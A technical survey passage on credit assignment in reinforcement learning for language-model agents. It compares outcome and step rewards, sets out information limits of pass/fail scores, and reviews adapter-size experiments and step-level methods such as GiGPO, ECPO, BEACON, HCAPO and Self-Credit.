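Intermediate checks greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a middle case where the learner sees labels only every k steps. Suppose that in a 40-step task, a check after every fifth step reported whether the last five actions were all correct. A random agent passes each check once in 32 attempts, so it would need about 86 episodes on average to pass all eight at least once. This assumes that later checks still work after an earlier mistake.

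Most agent tasks are easier than the all-success problem. A coding agent, for example, can usually repair a mistake, and many patches may pass the tests. Ren and Xie use a quantity κ to describe which objectives remain learnable. It compares the difference between two sets of step rewards with the difference between the outcomes they produce. In the all-success problem, κ is at least 2^(H−1), because two correct sequences that differ at one step give different outcomes in only two of every 2^H random episodes. A second quantity, χ, measures a similar loss of information when the learner works backwards from later values to earlier ones. If both are moderate and the objective meets some regularity conditions, a version of OPAC needs a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with H.

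### Learning from fresh episodes

An online agent can choose which episodes to collect, but it has to find the useful ones. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that explores by optimism. In each round, it picks the pair of value function and step-reward model that predicts the highest total reward from the start, after a penalty for fitting past outcomes badly or for inconsistency between the two. It then runs one episode for each h from 1 to H, following the resulting policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. Varying the switching point helps separate the contributions of early and late actions.

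Their coverage condition concerns the environment because the algorithm starts without a dataset. At each step, there must be a distribution over situation-action pairs such that no policy reaches any pair with more than C_cov times the probability the distribution assigns it. C_cov is small if all policies pass through mostly the same situations. With the total reward scaled to at most 1, the algorithm needs about C_cov · d · H³/ε² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is within about a factor of H of the number needed by a comparable method that sees step rewards.

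This guarantee requires fitting the reward model and the value function together. Chen and colleagues show that an algorithm that fits the reward model first and explores afterwards can keep collecting episodes that never correct the reward model's mistakes, and in the worst case it never learns a good policy. However, searching over both together is impractical for large models. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm for environments in which each action has a fixed result, but its bound grows as H⁴.

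They also construct a problem in which outcome scores are exponentially worse than step rewards. It has only two steps, and the agent knows in advance how its actions change the situation, but not the d numbers that the rewards depend on. With step rewards, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best policy. With outcome scores, the agent needs at least e^(cd) episodes, for some constant c, even to come within 0.1. Doubling d therefore squares this minimum, while it only quadruples the number of episodes that is enough with step rewards.

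This happens because the sum of the two rewards contains less information than the separate rewards. Chen and colleagues show that learning from the sum is as hard as a known search problem, in which the score stays flat unless the agent's choice is already close to an unknown direction. When there are many dimensions, almost no choice is close enough. The number of episodes needed can therefore grow exponentially even without long delays, when just two rewards are added together.

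### Why outcome scores can sometimes be nearly as good

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a much more favorable conclusion about outcome scores. They also start from a fixed dataset and an additive reward, with the total scaled to at most 1. Their method fits a step-reward model to half the episodes, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any algorithm designed for step rewards. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the reward model misjudges the average reward of a policy by at most about

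H^(3/2) √(C_sa / n)

for n episodes, which means about C_sa · H³/ε² episodes for an error of ε. The extra cost of outcome scores is therefore at most polynomial in the horizon.

A reward model can get every total right while getting the steps wrong, for example by overrating the first half of each episode by 0.3 and underrating the second half by the same amount. To deal with such errors, the proof relies on episodes that pass through the same situation. Suppose the data contains two routes into a checkpoint and two routes out, in all four combinations. If the model overrated only one of the routes in, its totals would be wrong for the episodes that used that route. An error leaves all the totals correct only if both routes in share it and both routes out cancel it, and such an error also cancels for any new policy that uses these routes.

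Jia and colleagues conclude that if step rewards do work better in experiments, the algorithms are probably at fault, not the outcome scores themselves. This seems to contradict the exponential results, but the proofs cover different problems:

| Problem | Episodes with outcome scores | Episodes with step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, additive reward, total up to H | H⁴/ε², necessary and sufficient when coverage is good | At least H³/ε² |
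| Fixed data, additive reward, total up to 1 | C_sa · H³/ε² sufficient | At least C_sa/ε² |
| Fixed random data, every step must succeed | About 2^H necessary | 1 in the example |
| Fresh episodes, additive reward, total up to 1 | C_cov · d · H³/ε² sufficient | About a factor of H fewer |
| Fresh episodes, two steps, d unknown numbers | e^(cd) necessary | d²/ε² sufficient |

The extra factor of H that Ren and Xie found is consistent with "no harder up to polynomial factors", since H is itself a polynomial factor. Their exponential result applies when the total reward is the product of the step rewards, whereas Jia and colleagues assume it is the sum. In the two-step problem of Chen and colleagues, the guarantee for step rewards depends on the mathematical form of the reward function, not on coverage.

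For language models, the main issue is what counts as the same situation. If the situation is the full text so far, two episodes that have diverged can never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models treated token by token, C_sa essentially becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole episodes. In the all-success problem, C_sa is 2, but the ratio for whole episodes is 2^H. The bound is still polynomial in H on paper, but its coverage term can grow exponentially.

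An agent may be able to recover some of the benefit. Two coding episodes can run different commands and leave the repository in the same state. A reward model that detected this could compare the two episodes, but GRPO doesn't compare episodes this way.

Jia and colleagues also analyze learners that can restart an episode from the middle and observe the outcome. Such a learner can estimate each action's advantage under a reference policy and use it as a step reward. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged for any reference policy. The sum of the advantages a new policy collects equals, on average, its improvement over the reference policy, so maximizing one maximizes the other. Using the value Q(s, a) as the step reward instead can lead to a worse policy. The method still needs more data, because every restart uses part of another episode.

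### What changes with a pretrained model

The lower bounds in the table assume a learner with no idea which actions are promising, but a pretrained model usually has a very good idea. The agent in the earlier 50-step example succeeded once in about 194 episodes, while one choosing at random between two actions at each step would succeed once in about 10¹⁵. But the expected number of episodes needed for a success still grows exponentially with the number of steps. At 200 steps and the same 90% accuracy per step, the agent would succeed about once in 1.4 billion episodes.

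Each upper bound applies only to the algorithm in its proof. Unlike PPO and GRPO, OPAC and the methods of Jia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues build an explicit model of step rewards. Efroni and colleagues point out that the number of episodes REINFORCE needs can grow exponentially with H when exploration is difficult.

Two more recent analyses include both a pretrained model and policy gradients. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model in which training changes only the final layer and each prompt has one correct response. If the base model gives that response with probability at least α, a form of policy gradient raises the probability to 1 − ε after about

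(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored attempts, where γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. Apart from logarithmic factors, the length of the response matters only through α. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is therefore in a far better position than the 2^H bound would suggest.

For prompts on which the base model does little better than random guessing, however, outcome rewards can require a number of attempts exponential in the length of the response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no other training algorithm avoids this. If the learner can check after each token whether the response is still correct (a process reward), the number of attempts grows only linearly with length. In their experiment, training with outcome rewards left the average probability of a correct response at zero for prompts that started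 near zero, while training with process rewards raised it.

Even a capable base model does not guarantee fast learning. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best response. REINFORCE can still take a number of updates exponential in 1/√ε to learn it, even with exact, noise-free gradients. The average reward rises throughout, but the model first becomes more likely to give good responses that are not the best. This makes the best response so rare that the gradient towards it almost disappears.

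Sampling repeatedly from the untrained model would have found that response within a few attempts. The trap depends on partial credit, at least in a problem with a single prompt like this one. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the average reward is the probability of a best response, so the two always rise and fall together. Partial credit makes early progress easier, but it can move the policy away from the best solution.

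A common safeguard penalizes the model for moving away from a reference, usually the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that this does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal performance is also weak enough to let the best response become rare. Periodically resetting the reference to the latest version of the model does help, because each stage then needs only a small improvement and the penalty can be strong. They prove that, for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with these resets, the number of samples and updates depends on how often the base model produces the best response. These guarantees again assume fixed features and treat each response as a single action, so they don't extend directly to an agent whose environment responds unpredictably at every turn.

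## How much information one reward carries

On average, one pass-or-fail score gives the learner at most one bit of information. This simple limit from information theory holds for any task scored this way, whereas the number of episodes in a proof depends on the kind of problem. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, learning that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, so rarer events are more informative and near-certain ones give almost no information.

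### The one-bit ceiling

If an agent succeeds with probability p, a success gives it −log₂ p bits and a failure gives it −log₂(1 − p). The average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is the entropy of the score:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
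| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

At a 1% success rate, one success carries 6.6 bits, but the agent needs about 100 episodes to get it. The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gains only 0.08 bits per episode. A finer score can carry more information. If the reward is the fraction of ten subgoals that the agent reached, it has eleven possible values and carries at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

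A score's entropy limits how much information it can carry about how to do the task, and most of that entropy can come from chance. In the earlier example with 20 choices, the agent succeeds half the time, so each score has an entropy of one bit. But picking the right option at choice 7 raises the success rate only from 40% to 60%, so the score carries at most 1 − H(0.6) ≈ 0.03 bits about which option is right. If all we know at the start is that exactly one choice matters, there are 40 possibilities for which choice it is and which option is better. Identifying the correct one takes 5.3 bits, so even a perfect algorithm would need roughly 180 episodes to do so with near certainty.

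The one-bit figure is even more misleading when success is rare. In the 40-step task where every step must succeed, a random agent succeeds once in 2⁴⁰ episodes, so each score carries about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits on average. Identifying the correct sequence takes 40 bits, and therefore about a trillion episodes, rather than the 40 that one bit per episode would suggest. This is in line with the exponential lower bound that Ren and Xie proved.

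In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, Bledden shows the same effect with a small experiment. A small neural network had to memorize one number between 1 and N. In supervised learning, the network saw the number. In reinforcement learning, it found out at the end of the episode only whether its guess was exactly right. In a third version, it received a reward at each step based on how close its guess was.

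| Problem size N | Episodes, supervised | Episodes, end-of-episode reward | Episodes, distance-based step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 19 | 7,004 |
| 100 | 2 | 129 | Not learned in 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 599 | Not learned in 10,000 |

Identifying a number between 1 and 100 takes 6.6 bits of information, so a learner gaining one bit per episode could find it in seven episodes. Each episode would have to halve the remaining candidates, for example by testing whether the number is above 50. An exact-match reward shows only whether a guess is correct. A random first guess has a 1% chance of being right and yields 0.08 bits on average, which is why the number of episodes needed grows almost in proportion to N.

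The distance-based reward contained far more information, since the exact distance from one guess leaves at most two candidates. Training with it still failed, which Bledden attributes to the network getting stuck on near misses that earned partial credit. A more informative reward helps only if the algorithm can use the information. Bledden also tried the task with a language model, but only 3 of 120 runs converged, so the results apply only to the small network.

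### The cost of a bit

How much an agent can learn from a given amount of computation depends on two terms:

bits per unit of computation = episodes per unit of computation × bits per episode

Longer episodes reduce the first term, and success rates far from 50% reduce the second. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord focuses on the first term and estimates that training on the longest tasks yields less than one bit of information per million generated tokens.

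Ord's estimate starts from results on HCAST, a set of software and research tasks from the evaluation organization METR. METR allowed OpenAI's model o3 about 16 million input and output tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit of information, so at a 50% success rate the reward provides at most one bit per million output tokens.

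Ord compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. By this estimate, pretraining provides roughly a million times as much information per token as training on rewards, or more.

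The episode length of a million tokens is the least certain part of this estimate. The coding episodes that Zhang cites averaged 131,000 tokens, which would give up to 7.6 bits per million tokens at a 50% success rate and 0.6 at 1%. Reasoning without tools takes fewer tokens. Ord uses a round figure of 10,000 tokens for the mathematics answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which gives at most 100 bits per million tokens. All these rates are far below pretraining's, but they differ by a factor of more than 100. Episodes also tend to lengthen during training, which lowers the rate further.

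The second term, bits per episode, also affects the comparison with supervised learning. Suppose a question has 1,000 equally likely answers. Showing the learner the right answer gives it about 10 bits, while telling it whether a random guess was right gives it 0.011 bits on average. With only two equally likely answers, both methods give one bit, because a wrong guess reveals the right answer. The disadvantage of a pass/fail score is therefore greatest when the agent has many plausible options and little idea which is best.

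Training methods can keep the success rate near 50%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding agents that attempted each task eight times. If only one or two attempts succeeded, the method replayed the first part of a successful attempt and let the agent continue from there. If six or seven succeeded, it replayed the first part of a failed attempt, which made the task harder. It updated the model only on the actions the agent took after the replayed part.

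On SWE-bench Verified, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the baseline's best score after 170 updates instead of 300, and in half the time. A 32-billion-parameter model reached a score similar to its baseline's 1.55 times as fast. Some of the time saved came from not having to generate the replayed steps.

Zhu and colleagues also used a smaller model on mathematics problems to separate the effect of helping on hard problems from that of hindering on easy ones. Helping on hard problems alone made training 1.13 times as fast, while doing both made it 1.92 times as fast. This fits the entropy formula, under which seven successes in eight attempts carry as little information as one. Entropy may not be the cause, though, because a 50% success rate also maximizes the share of groups with mixed results and the number of success-failure pairs to compare. The scores are averages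 over repeated evaluations, not over independent training runs.

### Tests with very small adapters

If training supplies few bits, a small set of adjustable weights should be enough to store what the model learns. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tests this prediction after giving a version of the one-bit argument specific to policy gradients.

A policy-gradient update multiplies the advantage by a direction, which is the change to the model's weights that would make the episode's actions more probable. Under the argument's assumptions, the direction depends on the model and chance but not on what the grader rewards, so all the information about the grader comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, regardless of episode length or model size.

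The assumption fits a mathematics answer that the model writes without interruption. It is less accurate for an agent that sees a test fail at turn 20 and changes its plan, because its later actions then carry some information about the grader. Even then, only the advantage determines whether the update encourages or discourages those actions.

Algorithms can also learn less than the ceiling allows. A group of eight failures at a 5% success rate carries about 0.6 bits in total, but GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same.

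For the test, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with LoRA adapters of different sizes. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and B and A are much smaller matrices. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B and rows in A. At rank 1, the smallest setting, the adapter had about 3 million weights, but it reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion.

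On the MATH dataset, the model attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each, so at one bit per attempt the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits of information. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per weight, so the rank-1 adapter had ample room for this information. In supervised training, where every token supplies information, smaller adapters did fall behind as training went on.

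In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fixed nearly all of the adapter at values derived from the original weights or chosen at random, leaving only 13 numbers to train. Training them with GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same numbers reached 83%.

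The 13 numbers took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The model evidently needed to retain only a tiny fraction of that to improve.

The size of the improvement is less clear. Morris and colleagues elsewhere list the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from another study, so some of the 15-point gain may depend on how they ran the test. Averaged across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every weight raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

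These results agree with the bit count but could have another explanation. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Gernitis reasoned that if information content determines the adapter size needed, richer rewards should require larger adapters. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH with either one score per answer or a larger model's score for every token. A rank-1 adapter matched full training with both rewards, reaching 55.0% against 55.3% for the single score and 42.7% against 42.0% for the token scores. Training with a third reward, which scored each reasoning step, collapsed at every adapter size.

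The test was probably too short to establish Gernitis's conclusion that the capacity argument is false. It used 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens each. At one bit per token, the richer reward supplied up to about 2.5 million bits, roughly what a rank-1 adapter for this model might hold. The results still show that a small adapter's success is weak evidence for the one-bit argument, since small adapters also worked with a reward that should carry far more information.

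### Why so few bits can be enough

In Gernitis's experiment, the model trained with the single score improved from 37.5% to about 52% after 1,600 answers. The rewards contained at most 1,600 bits (200 bytes) of information, about as much as two lines of text.

Part of the answer is that pretraining already supplies most of the knowledge a task requires. Choosing the best of 1,000 familiar strategies takes about 10 bits, while learning the language needed to express them takes far more. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 53.5% of MATH problems at least once in four sampled attempts, close to its single-attempt accuracy after fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that their models had the necessary mathematical knowledge and that training mainly had to change their style, for instance toward longer solutions.

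Much of the improvement during fine-tuning can come from the model itself rather than from information in the reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes earlier work in which Qwen2.5-Math models became substantially more accurate even when the rewards were random or wrong. Some researchers attribute this to the models having memorized test problems during pretraining.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers the broader explanation that a prompt can elicit useful behavior the model already has, which some random updates then happen to reinforce. In one test that replaced the question with random tokens, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the prompt also lacked a task instruction, while training with the instruction gave very different results. A reward decided by coin toss contains no information about correctness, so a gain in accuracy does not prove that the model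 learned the behavior from the reward.

Bits also differ in how useful they are. One bit about whether an attempt succeeded can help a model learn the task more than thousands of bits about phrasing. Morris and colleagues point out that supervised training makes the model imitate every token of an example, including wording irrelevant to the problem. A reward measures success directly, and its effects on irrelevant behavior average out over many attempts.

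This is less of an advantage when good examples are easy to get. At a 1% success rate, a correct example can supply the 6.6 bits of a success without the 100 episodes the agent would need, on average, to find one. If the agent has to generate the example itself, it still has to run those episodes.

The size of a gradient does not indicate how much information it contains. One pass/fail score can change billions of weights because the update multiplies the score by a direction vector with one entry per weight. The number of weights does not affect how much information the score provides about success. Similarly, doubling the learning rate doubles the update without adding information.

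A larger change in the weights does not necessarily mean a larger improvement. In Verma's measurements, reinforcement learning moved the weights about one-seventh as much as supervised fine-tuning but produced a larger gain. No weight moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights.

Ord accepts that bits differ in value and that the ceiling does not show how much a model learns. Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits the breadth of a model's skills more than their depth, so reinforcement learning can make a model excellent at the tasks it trains on but is less likely than pretraining to produce skills nobody aimed for. The bit count alone cannot settle this because it does not measure how much learning on one task helps with others.

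### What the score leaves out

The one-bit limit applies only to the pass/fail score, and the rest of the episode can carry more information. If a coding agent considers 1,000 files equally likely to contain a bug, an error message that identifies the right one carries about 10 bits, the most that ten pass/fail scores could carry. Scoring each of 40 turns as pass or fail could provide up to 40 bits, but fewer if the scores are predictable from one another.

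*STRIDE* (2026) notes that answers with fundamentally different mistakes can receive the same reward, so the learner cannot tell where or why each one went wrong.

Thinking Machines Lab says that reinforcement learning is not fundamentally limited to one bit per episode. An algorithm that also learned to predict what the environment would do could gain information from every command's output, even in a failed episode. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly trains the model to predict written feedback on its answers.

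GRPO processes the error message because the message is part of the context in which the agent chose its later actions. But if all eight attempts fail, the message has no effect on the weights, even if it included the name of the faulty file. An agent with the same message in its context can open that file on its next turn.

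## Experiments that give separate credit to individual steps

If poor credit assignment makes training slow and data-hungry, better credit assignment should produce a better agent from the same number of episodes. Researchers can test this by keeping the model, tasks and number of attempts fixed, and replacing GRPO's single advantage per episode with one that varies by step. A higher final score shows that the agent learned more from its episodes. To measure how many episodes a method saves, researchers need a learning curve, which plots performance over training, or runs with different numbers of episodes.

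### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Eight attempts at one task start in the same place and often pass through the same room or web page. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these overlaps in a method called GiGPO. It begins with the ordinary GRPO advantage of each episode, A_E. It then collects every visit to a given state s, across attempts and within a single attempt, and computes the discounted return from each visit onward:

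R_t = Σ_k γ^(k−t) r_k, summed from step t to the end

With γ = 0.95, a success counts for 5% less with each further step it takes to arrive. The step's advantage is

A_t = A_E + ω (R_t − mean_s) / F_s

where mean_s is the average return over all visits to s, F_s is either the standard deviation of those returns or simply 1, and ω is set to 1.

Suppose an agent in WebShop, the simulated online store, opens the wrong product from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right one and buys it two steps later. In another attempt, it clicks "next page" from the same results and never finds the product. With a reward of 1 for success, the right click has a discounted return of 0.90, the wrong click 0.81 and "next page" 0. Subtracting the mean gives +0.33, +0.24 and −0.57. The ranking is correct, but the wrong click still receives positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

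Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on WebShop and on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Each of 150 iterations used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, for a total of 19,200 episodes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld from GRPO's 77.6% to 90.8%, and on WebShop from 66.1% to as much as 75.2%. GiGPO's extra arithmetic took about half a second of each six-minute iteration.

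These are final scores, and the paper plots GiGPO's success rate during training without showing GRPO's for comparison. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about the number of episodes, because it varied the number of attempts per task on ALFWorld. With the smaller model, GiGPO reached 71.9% using four attempts per task, while GRPO reached 72.8% using eight. On this benchmark, then, comparing actions state by state helped about as much as doubling the number of episodes.

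GiGPO depends on recognizing when two states are the same, and it reduces to GRPO if no state recurs. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups Feng and colleagues formed contained only one visit, so most states allowed some comparison.

False matches are another risk. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GiGPO's groups as steps with identical observations. In a sample episode that Feng and colleagues print, the agent visits a countertop at turn 4 while looking for an egg and returns at turn 10 carrying a heated one. The observation is word for word the same both times, but the agent should keep searching the first time and put the egg down the second time. Zhang proves more generally that if something missing from the text determined which action the agent took, the recorded text, actions and rewards may not be enough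 to tell even whether an action helped or hurt.

### When a lucky action gets the credit

Li and colleagues found that GiGPO's training became unstable in its later stages and traced this to states where the agent nearly always takes the same action. In their example, eight attempts pass through one state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. One takes action B and succeeds. GiGPO gives B a step advantage of +0.38, while A's average over its seven attempts is −0.05, so the step-level term favors B even though the agent has tried it only once.

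How often this happens follows from simple probability. If A truly succeeds 85% of the time and B 50%, the chance that B's one attempt succeeds while at least one of A's seven fails is

0.5 × (1 − 0.85⁷) ≈ 0.34

The problem, which Li and colleagues call "divergent anchor bias", is mainly one of variance. Bias is error that remains even after averaging many samples, while variance is the scatter from one sample to the next. Averaged over both its successes and its failures, B's advantage before any division by the standard deviation is 7/8 × (0.5 − 0.85) ≈ −0.31, which correctly discourages B. The errors would cancel over many groups, but each update uses only a few.

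Assigning credit to individual steps can leave less data for each comparison. GRPO compares whole episodes, so it uses all eight attempts but mixes the effects of every step. A comparison at one state excludes the effects of earlier steps, but it may draw on only one or two visits to that state, and everything that happens later in the episode still adds noise.

Li and colleagues' method, ECPO, accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. It replaces the average return G_u of each action u with a value closer to the state's overall average:

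m_u = (n_u G_u + κ · mean_s) / (n_u + κ)

where n_u is the number of times the agent took the action and κ is 2. An action taken once keeps a third of its distance from the average, and one taken seven times keeps seven-ninths. The bias is that a rare action that really is better also loses two-thirds of its lead. The full advantage is

A_t = A_E + ω ρ_s (m_u − mean_s) / σ_s

Here σ_s is the spread of the adjusted values m_u, and ρ_s is a reliability weight based on the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains.

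With the smaller model, ECPO raised success from GiGPO's 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. With the larger model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 percentage points. On ALFWorld, the two methods improved together until about step 60 of 150, then separated as states with lopsided evidence grew from 9% to 28% of the total. The standard deviation of the reward late in training fell from 0.746 to 0.555. ECPO with eight attempts per task also beat GiGPO with ten, by 92.7% to 90.6%.

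The result is better supported than the explanation for it. In the seven-to-one example, dividing by the spread of the adjusted values undoes most of the adjustment and gives B a step advantage of 1.34, compared with 0.38 under GiGPO. The reliability weight alone would cut this to about 0.03, but the experiments used a minimum weight of 0.5 for qualifying states at least seven steps into an episode, which leaves 0.67. Some of the added stability may instead come from giving every use of an action in a state the same averaged credit, so that one unlucky failure of A no longer produces a large penalty.

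Researchers have since kept looking for the right weight to give step-level credit. *AdaStep* (2026) adjusts it separately for each group of matching states, while *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* sets it from the probability the model gave to its own response.

### Dividing an episode at milestones

A household task has natural stages, such as finding an egg, heating it and putting it down. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, use these stages in a method called BEACON. A simple detector watches for observable changes, such as the agent picking up an object, and cuts the episode into segments at each one. If segment k ends in a milestone at step t_k, each of its steps earns

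r_t = R_ms γ^(t_k − t)

where R_ms is a fixed milestone reward and γ is 0.95. Steps after the last milestone earn nothing. The algorithm compares each step with attempts that reached the same milestone:

A_t = A_E + λ (r_t − r̄_k)

where r̄_k is the average reward per step in segment k across those attempts and λ is 1.

For example, suppose one attempt picks up the egg after two steps and another after five. With a milestone reward of 1, the average reward per step is 0.94. The slower attempt's first step gets 0.81 − 0.94 = −0.13 and its last step gets +0.06. This credit does not depend on whether the agent later drops the egg, although A_E does. Within a segment, the credit depends only on distance from the milestone, so a pointless step just before the milestone gets more credit than a necessary step at the start.

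With the smaller model, BEACON reached 91.4% on ALFWorld against GRPO's 72.8%, and 75.6% on WebShop against 56.8%. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, it reached 45.3% against 21.1%. Wang and colleagues' learning curves on ALFWorld are the clearest direct evidence of faster learning among these experiments. Over 150 iterations with the same settings, BEACON passed 60% success by iteration 50 and GRPO by iteration 120.

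Much of that speed probably comes from information about partial progress that GRPO doesn't use. Between 39% and 47% of GRPO's attempts completed at least one milestone but failed the task, and GRPO scored them the same as attempts that completed none. When Wang and colleagues placed five milestones at random positions, the success rate fell to 74.2%, barely above GRPO's. When they hid half of the real milestones, it was still 82.8%. Dividing the episode therefore helps little unless the divisions mark real progress. The ablations do not include a version of GRPO that uses the number of completed milestones as its outcome reward. That comparison would show how much of the gain depends on crediting each step separately.

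Partial credit can also teach an agent to reach milestones without completing the task. This happened on ALFWorld when BEACON was trained without its episode-level term, so its success rate fell to 23.4%. On WebShop, where milestones track the final goal more closely, the success rate without that term was still 67.9%.

Wang and colleagues report that BEACON's lead grows with task length, from 20 points on short ALFWorld tasks to 39 on long ones. But their baseline scores for long tasks are identical to Feng and colleagues' scores for a single task type, in which the agent must find and place two objects. The wider gap could reflect how well milestones suit that kind of task rather than its length.

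### Asking in hindsight which actions mattered

After a success, an observer who knows the outcome can often tell which actions led to it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, have the model itself play this part in a method called HCAPO. In theory, the credit for an action depends on the ratio

ρ_t = h(a_t | s_t, outcome) / π(a_t | s_t)

which compares the action's probability given the successful outcome with its ordinary probability. An action that becomes three times as likely in hindsight gets three times the credit.

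HCAPO estimates this ratio in a single pass over the finished episode. It adds the successful outcome to the model's input, computes the average per-token probability of each action, divides by the mean of these values over the episode and clips the result. Multiplying by the discounted reward G_t gives Q_t = ρ_t G_t, and the advantage is

A_t = A_E + ω (Q_t − mean(Q)) / std(Q)

In successful episodes, the algorithm sets negative values of the second term to zero, so this hindsight term cannot penalize any step.

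Dividing by the episode's mean changes what the ratio measures. Suppose an obvious action has probability 0.9 with or without hindsight, and a less obvious one rises from 0.2 to 0.6 with hindsight. The theoretical ratios, which divide each action's probability with hindsight by its probability without it, are 1 and 3. HCAPO instead divides both hindsight probabilities by their mean, 0.75, and gets 1.2 and 0.8, which reverses the order. The estimate can therefore favor predictable actions over ones that the outcome shows to be important.

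HCAPO still scored higher than GRPO. With GiGPO's settings, and therefore its budget of 19,200 episodes, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. A version of HCAPO that spread credit over neighboring steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld. The main comparison is of final scores. The accompanying curves show changes in behavior, with HCAPO's WebShop episodes shortening to about 5.8 steps while GRPO's stayed near 7.8. The hindsight pass took 8.3% of training time.

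### Having the model cite its decisive turns

Research tasks on the web are closer to the long episodes that make credit assignment hard. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), when an agent's context fills up, the agent replaces it with a summary that cites, by number, the turns that supplied important evidence. A model rewarded for its own citations could cite every turn, so the algorithm checks the citations against the other attempts at the same question. It treats two search turns as matching if they retrieved mostly the same documents.

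The method multiplies the episode's ordinary advantage by a weight for each turn, A_t = w_t A. Turns without citations have a weight of 1. For cited turns the weight depends on where matching citations appear:

| Result of this attempt | Attempts that cite a matching turn | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least two successes and no failures | w_s, the largest bonus |
| Success | At least one failure | 1 |
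| Success | Any other case | β, the standard bonus |
| Failure | At least two failures and no successes | w_f, a stronger penalty |
| Failure | Any other case | 1 |

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of difficult search questions, and tested them on 83 others. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 47.0% correctly after training with Self-Credit and 33.3% after training with GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% with Self-Credit and 27.7% with GRPO. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, a smaller Gemma model scored 39.2% with Self-Credit and 34.3% with GRPO.

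GRPO had no way to summarize its context, so these gaps combine the effects of adding summaries and giving turns different credit. SUPO is a fairer baseline because it trains the agent to write summaries but gives every turn the same credit. It scored 36.9% and 32.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, so the remaining 10.1 and 8.5 points come from the citations and weights. The larger model's citations matched the searches that found key documents with an F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, of 59.7%, compared with 43.1% for citing every turn.

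The ablations are harder to interpret. Removing only the penalty for repeated failures reduced the larger model's score to 34.9%, below the 41.0% it reached with all the cross-checking removed, a difference of five answers on 83 questions.

In Yin and colleagues' plot of training reward over about 115 steps, Self-Credit ends well above GRPO. However, the larger model trained with Self-Credit averaged 39 turns per test question, compared with 13 for the one trained with GRPO. Comparing the methods by training steps or episodes therefore understates how many tokens and tool calls Self-Credit uses.

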